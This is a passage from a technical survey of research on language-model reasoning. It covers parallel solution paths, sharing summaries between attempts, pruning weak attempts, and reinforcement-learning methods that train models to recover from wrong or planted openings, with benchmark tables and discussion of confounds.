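| 1.5B | 128,000 (8 paths) | 49.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% |
| 7B | 32,000 (2 paths) | 68.8% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| 7B | 64,000 (4 paths) | 69.5% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| 7B | 128,000 (8 paths) | 68.9% | 76.4% | 77.0% |

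ParaThinker with eight paths beat the best single long solution by 12.3 points in the smaller model and 7.5 in the larger. Most of that gain comes from making several attempts, since voting alone gained 9.5 and 6.9 points.

Wen and colleagues report that ParaThinker beats voting by 4.3 points for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger, averaged over two, four and eight paths. The two-path comparison raises these averages, because a vote between two different answers is a tie. With eight paths, the advantages were 2.8 and 0.6 points.

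Voting can also be combined with ParaThinker. On AIME 2024, a vote over 16 independent solutions by the smaller model scored 47.8%. A vote over the answers from four ParaThinker runs with four paths each, also 16 paths in total, scored 53.0%.

The merging step needs training. When the researchers pasted eight ordinary solutions by the smaller model into one long text, the model averaged 35.7% on final answers written from that text, far below a single attempt. They attribute this to the way models represent position in long texts, which gives the earlier solutions less weight.

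ParaThinker scored 48.1% on AIME 2024 when it stopped all eight paths as soon as the first one finished, and 42.5% when it waited for all of them. Wen and colleagues think stopping early helps because it keeps the paths equal in length, which prevents one from dominating. Another possible reason is that the first path to finish is more likely to be right, since shorter solutions to a problem tend to be correct more often.

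#### Splitting a small budget

Adding parallel paths helps only if each path has enough tokens to finish. On AIME 2024, the best number of paths for the 1.5-billion-parameter model varied with the token limit.

| Total token limit | 1 path | 2 paths | 4 paths | 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 23.5% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,000 | 26.1% | 29.2% | 30.2% | 22.3% |
| 32,000 | 28.3% | 34.8% | 38.1% | 35.0% |
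| 64,000 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 43.3% | 41.5% |
| 128,000 | 27.4% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 48.1% |

Eight paths that share 8,000 tokens get 1,000 each, and few AIME solutions are that short. If they share 128,000, they can use the extra tokens that a single path can't.

Writing 16 paths at once took less than twice as long as writing one, because a chip generating a single text spends most of its time loading the model's parameters from memory, and one load can serve all 16. This measurement used one question at a time, but a busy commercial service already shares each load among many users, so extra paths would probably slow it down more.

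#### Sharing notes between attempts

When attempts run independently, the model can't use results from one to catch mistakes in another. LeaP, the method in *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, shares summaries between attempts while they are still running. Every few thousand tokens, the model summarizes each attempt's approach and results in at most 256 tokens. A program then passes each attempt the summaries of a few others. Sending the summaries least like an attempt's own, or a mixture of similar and dissimilar ones, worked better than sending only similar ones.

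In the test with bad beginnings, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 19.88 points without exchanged summaries and by 7.81 points with them. Both figures are rough because the test had only ten questions. Exchanging summaries also raised the model's ordinary accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.5% to 77.3%, so the smaller drop may partly reflect a general improvement.

More surprisingly, exchange between paths improved accuracy even when none of them had started well. When the first 30% of every path came from a failed solution, accuracy was 41.9% with exchange and 28.8% without. When 43% of the paths had started well, paths with exchange did better than independent paths that had all started well.

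These summaries arrive in the middle of a chain of thought, as an inserted "Wait" does, but they do change the model's course. They probably work better because the model can compare its own result with another, and a difference between them is a specific reason to look for a mistake.

Exchanging summaries helped most when it happened early. With a single exchange, the 14-billion-parameter model scored highest on AIME 2024, at 69.5%, when the exchange came after about 4,000 tokens. Later exchanges helped less. In QwQ-32B, 18% of paths changed course after an exchange at 8,000 tokens, but only 6% did after one at 24,000. This fits the idea that reasoning becomes more settled as it goes on, although the paths still running at 24,000 tokens are mostly on harder problems.

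The headline results compare one path that receives help from other paths with one that doesn't, but the helped path requires running all the others too. A fairer comparison is between votes over the same number of paths, with and without exchange. On three contests, single paths by the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% alone and 60.9% with exchange. A vote over 32 independent paths scored 66.7%, and a vote over 32 paths with exchange scored 67.8%, only 1.1 points more.

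Exchange lowered the voting result by 1.1 points in the model with 1.5 billion parameters and raised it by 2.2 points in the model with 7 billion. One of the contests has only ten problems, so a single problem there moves the average by 3.3 points, more than any of these differences. Exchange seems mostly to lead individual paths to the answer that a vote would have chosen anyway.

Training a model to write and use the summaries helped more. After fine-tuning on solutions that included exchanges, the three models scored 2.2 to 7.8 points higher in the vote than copies fine-tuned on ordinary solutions.

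#### Dropping weak attempts early

Parallel methods use most of their tokens on attempts that won't affect the answer. Liao and colleagues found that a wrong first step often leads to a wrong final answer, so they sample many first steps, score them with a reward model (a separate model trained to judge reasoning) and continue only the most promising. They report that this reduces computation by up to 70% without losing accuracy.

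An example shows how savings of that size are possible. Sixteen complete solutions of 5,000 tokens each take 80,000 tokens. Writing only the first 500 tokens of each takes 8,000, and finishing the best four takes another 18,000. The total is 26,000, about a third as many, not counting the reward model's computation.

Pruning this way works only if the scores can separate good and bad attempts at the same problem. Bulut's probe could not separate them from the first 512 tokens of a solution. But Liao and colleagues let the first step run until the model writes "Alternatively". By then it has often reached an answer, so the reward model has much more to score. Pruning after a few hundred tokens would use less compute, but it would probably discard good attempts almost as often as bad ones.

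## Training models to recover from wrong beginnings

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers can teach a model to recover from mistakes, but only if some of its attempts go wrong. Such attempts are rare on questions the model nearly always solves.

### Why easy questions give so little training signal

Most of the experiments below use a training method called GRPO, or a close variant of it. The model writes a group of solutions to each question, and each solution gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

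$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If every solution in the group is correct, every reward equals the average, all the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

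For a question that the model solves with probability $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A correct solution has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If we multiply each advantage by how often it occurs, both products have magnitude $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so this is the question's weight in training. The weight is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.22 at $p = 0.95$.

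The loss is greater than this when groups are small. If a model solves a question 95% of the time, the chance that all 16 solutions in a group are correct is $0.95^{16}$, or 44%. At 99%, the chance is 85%. Kim and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weight is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0475 at $p = 0.95$.

Questions that a model never solves have the same problem. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), about 88% of roughly 78,000 mathematics problems gave gpt-oss-120b no advantage signal.

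Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to improve first attempts more than later corrections. *First Try Matters* (2025) measured this in two reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the first answer in the chain of thought became more accurate by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the reflection that followed it added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The models may still have become better at recovering from early mistakes, because an answer counts as a correct first try even if the model fixed a mistake on the way to it.

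A model can also learn to say it made a mistake without learning to fix it. In *Where RL Breaks* (2026), about 7% of the solutions that OLMo2-1B wrote late in its training on grade-school problems contained phrases associated with failure, many of them similar to "there's a mistake" or "Let's recheck". Those solutions succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Part of the gap may exist because the model used these phrases more on harder problems. But after further training on text that contained the phrases, the model used them more often and succeeded more often after using them.

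### Starting from the model's own rare failures

A model that solves a question 95% of the time still sometimes fails, and training can start from the opening of a failed solution. Kim and colleagues call this failure-prefix conditioning. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the 2,147 questions mentioned earlier that the model nearly always solves. They cut each failed solution at every tenth of its length, sampled 32 continuations from each cut, and chose for each question an opening from which the model succeeded about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to continue from these openings, with 16 continuations per group.

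Training treats the prefix as part of the question, so the updates apply only to the new text and the model isn't rewarded for writing the error. In a version that needs less compute, the researchers skipped the search for the best place to cut the failed solution and always kept its first half.

They compared these two versions with ordinary training on the same easy questions and with ordinary training on 2,147 new questions that the model solved about half the time. The table shows each model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the effect of starting it from the first 30% of its own failed or successful solutions to 131 MATH-500 questions.

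| Training | Average accuracy | Change after a failed opening | Change after a successful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | −12.0 | +20.0 |
| Easy questions, no prefix | 40.7% | −13.1 | +16.5 |
| Medium questions, no prefix | 44.0% | −16.9 | +19.1 |
| Failed prefix, 50% success | 44.5% | −6.5 | +12.1 |
| Failed prefix, first half | 44.3% | −3.3 | +12.3 |

Ordinary training on the easy questions barely improved accuracy, as the formula predicts. Training on failed prefixes from the same questions raised average accuracy by 3.9 points, about as much as training on new, medium-difficulty questions. The half-point difference between the two is too small to matter, and it nearly vanished (44.5% against 44.4%) when the model trained on medium questions had a limit of 12,000 tokens instead of 8,000. The advantage of training on failed prefixes is therefore that it needs no new questions.

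Training on the medium questions is also the best control for general skill. It raised the model's test scores as much as training on the failed prefixes did, but a failed opening then lowered the model's accuracy by more than it had before training. Better general skill therefore doesn't guarantee better recovery, and it doesn't explain the smaller losses in the last two rows.

With only 131 questions, the difference between 6.5 and 12.0 could be due to chance if it were the only evidence. The result is more convincing because both versions show it, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern at other prefix lengths.

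A more serious problem is that each model continued from its own failures. Training may have changed which mistakes the model makes, or how early, as well as its ability to recover. Running all five models from the same set of wrong openings would separate these possibilities.

However, the trained models benefit about 8 points less from correct openings than the untrained model does. This is largely the same change that makes them lose less after bad openings. The training was still worthwhile for the model's ordinary attempts, since overall accuracy rose. It could be less worthwhile for a model that has to finish work that someone else has started correctly.

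The method also needs a lot of sampling. Finding the rare failures took 3.32 billion tokens and choosing where to cut them took another 1.94 billion, although the researchers estimate that simple shortcuts would reduce the total to about 0.75 billion. The prefixes become less useful as the model improves. Training twice as long on the same prefixes brought no further gain, but a second round with new failures raised average accuracy to 45.0%.

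Mixing the failed prefixes with the training questions that the model solved less reliably gave only 42.3%, worse than the prefixes alone. The researchers don't know why, and they tested only this one small model.

### Practice at recovery, or just harder questions?

A failed prefix makes an easy question harder, so the gain might come from a success rate better suited to training and not from practice at recovery. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for controlling the success rate. The model makes eight attempts at each question. If one or two succeed, it later continues from part of a successful attempt, and if six or seven succeed, it continues from part of a failed one. The method adjusts the prefix lengths to keep the success rate near 50%.

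On mathematics problems, a model with 4 billion parameters converged after 211 training steps with the ordinary method and after 110 with both successful and failed prefixes. With only the successful prefixes, it took 186 steps, so the failed ones account for most of the speed-up. But Zhu and colleagues measured only how fast the model learned and didn't measure how well it recovered, so their results fit either explanation.

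Supervised training can use the same prefixes. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) fine-tunes a model on successful continuations of its own wrong openings, again leaving the openings out of the training objective. This avoids a weakness of the Sudoku experiment, where models learned to catch planted errors but missed most of their own.

### Wrong openings from a weaker model

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took the wrong openings for *DenoiseRL* from a weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They had it attempt 7,500 competition problems, saved its failed solutions, and trained two larger models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, to continue from the beginnings of those solutions.

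Each problem has its own prefix length, which changes during training. If $\rho$ is the share of the failed solution that the model sees and $a$ the share of its 16 continuations that end correctly, the next value is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

kept between 0 and 0.5. When all 16 continuations succeed, the prefix grows by 5% of the failed solution, and when only half succeed, it shrinks by the same amount. The target of 75% is above the theoretical optimum, but this matters little, because $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$ is 0.43, still 87% of the maximum. Kim and colleagues likewise got nearly the same results with targets of 25%, 50% and 75%.

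In one problem, a school has between 150 and 200 students, and if one is absent, the rest divide equally into six sections. The task is to add up all possible enrolments. The weaker model correctly wrote the number of students as 6k + 1, but then placed 103 between 150 and 200 and ended with 193 + 199 = 392. The trained model went back to the conditions, found that k runs from 25 to 33, and added the nine possible enrolments to get the correct answer, 1,575.

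The table compares different sources of openings. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests and one test of general reasoning.

| Openings in training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| Wrong, from the weaker model | 42.2% | 44.9% |
| Correct, from the weaker model | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| Wrong, from the model itself before training | 40.7% | not tested |
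| Random tokens | 40.5% | not tested |

Training with correct openings gave poor results, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of wrong openings comes from learning to recover. The comparison does show that supplying an opening doesn't help by itself. But a correct opening also makes a problem easier, so the reward varies less on problems the model already solves. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of practicing recovery from the effect of difficulty.

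The model's own errors helped less than the weaker model's, perhaps because they misled the model less as training went on. In a separate run, the model's old errors lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points on average, but by only 2.2 points near the end. The weaker model's errors lowered it by 6.9 points on average and 3.9 near the end. A second round of new failures, like Kim and colleagues', would address this problem.

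This study doesn't rule out the possibility that longer answers explain the gains. During training, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 1,843 tokens per response, compared with 974 under ordinary GRPO. A model that writes almost twice as much may solve more problems because it does more calculation, even if it hasn't become better at correcting mistakes.

### Training the opening instead

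Sun and colleagues take the opposite approach and try to make wrong starts less common by training a model on only the opening of each solution. The model writes eight solutions to each question, then eight continuations from the first 15% of each solution. An opening's reward is the number of correct answers among its eight continuations and the original solution. The update changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the opening. Whenever accuracy on a validation set stops improving, the share of each solution used for training grows by 5 percentage points, up to 35%.

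They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on four mathematics contests and test sets and on GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 57.0% to 69.3%, compared with 64.4% after training on every token with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The lead over DAPO was about 5 points at all three sizes. The improved openings also raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by up to 9 points when it continued from them, while openings from the untrained model barely helped.

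Much of the gain seems to come from scoring each opening more reliably. With one continuation per opening instead of eight, average accuracy was only 60.5%, below DAPO's result, although that run may also have had fewer attempts to learn from. The token limit could also explain part of the gain. All the models had to finish within 10,240 tokens, which is tight for AIME problems, and the models trained with this method produced outputs up to 18% shorter than those trained with other methods.

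A model with better openings will need to recover less often, but may be no better at recovering when it starts badly. Sun and colleagues didn't test this. Training on openings could also reduce the variety that voting and other parallel methods depend on. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle changed the probabilities of opening choices 11 to 16 times as much as those of later steps. The model could still carry out the approaches it had stopped choosing.

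Experiments with agents suggest that preventing a mistake and recovering from it need separate training. In *PivotOPD*, He, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied household tasks in a text-based simulation, where a program can work out the best next action at every point. They replayed 72 failed attempts by Qwen3-8B in which the agent had taken a step away from its goal. Replacing the first such step with the best action raised the success rate from 8% to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying the best action for the next two turns helped almost as much, raising the rate to 58%.

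They then trained the model with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own text token by token. The median probability of repeating the mistake fell from 0.999 to less than 0.00001. But the model had not learned what to do instead. The best action still had a probability below 1%, so a group of eight attempts would rarely include it. When He and colleagues added explicit training on the turns after a mistake, the model recovered more than three times as often as with ordinary distillation.

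### Recovering from one wrong digit

The November 2026 test in *Steepest Paths First* is the most thorough attempt to separate better correction from other explanations. The researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary reinforcement learning on competition problems, with no wrong prefixes and its reasoning mode off. They then had it continue from the 193 pairs of partial solutions described earlier, where one version in each pair has a wrong digit in its last step, using up to 2,048 tokens per continuation.

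| Model | Accuracy after a correct prefix | Accuracy after a wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.4% | 8.8% |
| Adjusted to write longer answers | 44.8% | 17.9% |
| After 100 training steps, run A | 57.5% | 48.7% |
| After 100 training steps, run C | 58.3% | 53.8% |

Training raised accuracy by 18 to 19 points after a correct prefix and by 40 to 45 points after a wrong digit. General skill would raise both accuracies, but the gap between them also shrank, from 30.6 points to 8.8 in one run and 4.5 in the other.

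To test the effect of answer length, the researchers changed the untrained model's weights in a direction that makes it write more. The best change raised recovery to 17.9%, but doubling that change lowered it to 7.3%, as the model wrote at length without making progress. Longer answers therefore explain only a small part of the improvement.

The model might also have learned a stock phrase about rewriting the solution, since such phrases rose from 6.5% to about 35% of continuations after a wrong digit. But the rise in recovery reported earlier, from 7.8% to at least 40.1%, was among continuations without such a phrase. The model also didn't usually ignore the prefix and start again. At most 3.3% of the recoveries contained an explicit restart, and about half mentioned the altered digit within their first 500 characters.

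These controls are good evidence that the model became better at correcting this kind of error. The error is easy to find, though, because the wrong digit is in the last line the model reads before continuing. A mistaken strategy from a thousand tokens earlier would be much harder to find.

The result also seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that ordinary training on medium questions left their model no better at recovering. In both cases the model failed often enough for the rewards to vary. One likely explanation is that the models started with different abilities. The distilled DeepSeek model had learned to check its work from a much stronger model's solutions, while Qwen3-0.6B had its reasoning mode switched off and at first wrote short answers with little checking. *Steepest Paths First* attributes about 60% of the early gain in accuracy to habits the model already had,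 which training brought out. Some of the gain in recovery may have the same source. The kind of error may also matter, since one model had to correct a planted digit and the other a long stretch of its own reasoning.

Another control is to count how often a model "corrects" reasoning that was right. The Qwen3 model passed a simple version of this test, since it also did better after correct prefixes. *RIPPLE* (2026) measures false alarms directly in coding agents, using 400 partial runs in which nothing had gone wrong. An agent trained to recover intervened needlessly in 8.9% of them, compared with 71.5% for one prompted to reflect at regular intervals. Training on final outcomes alone led the agent to attempt too few recoveries. Its rate of attempts fell from 18% to 11%, although something had gone wrong in about 15% of cases.
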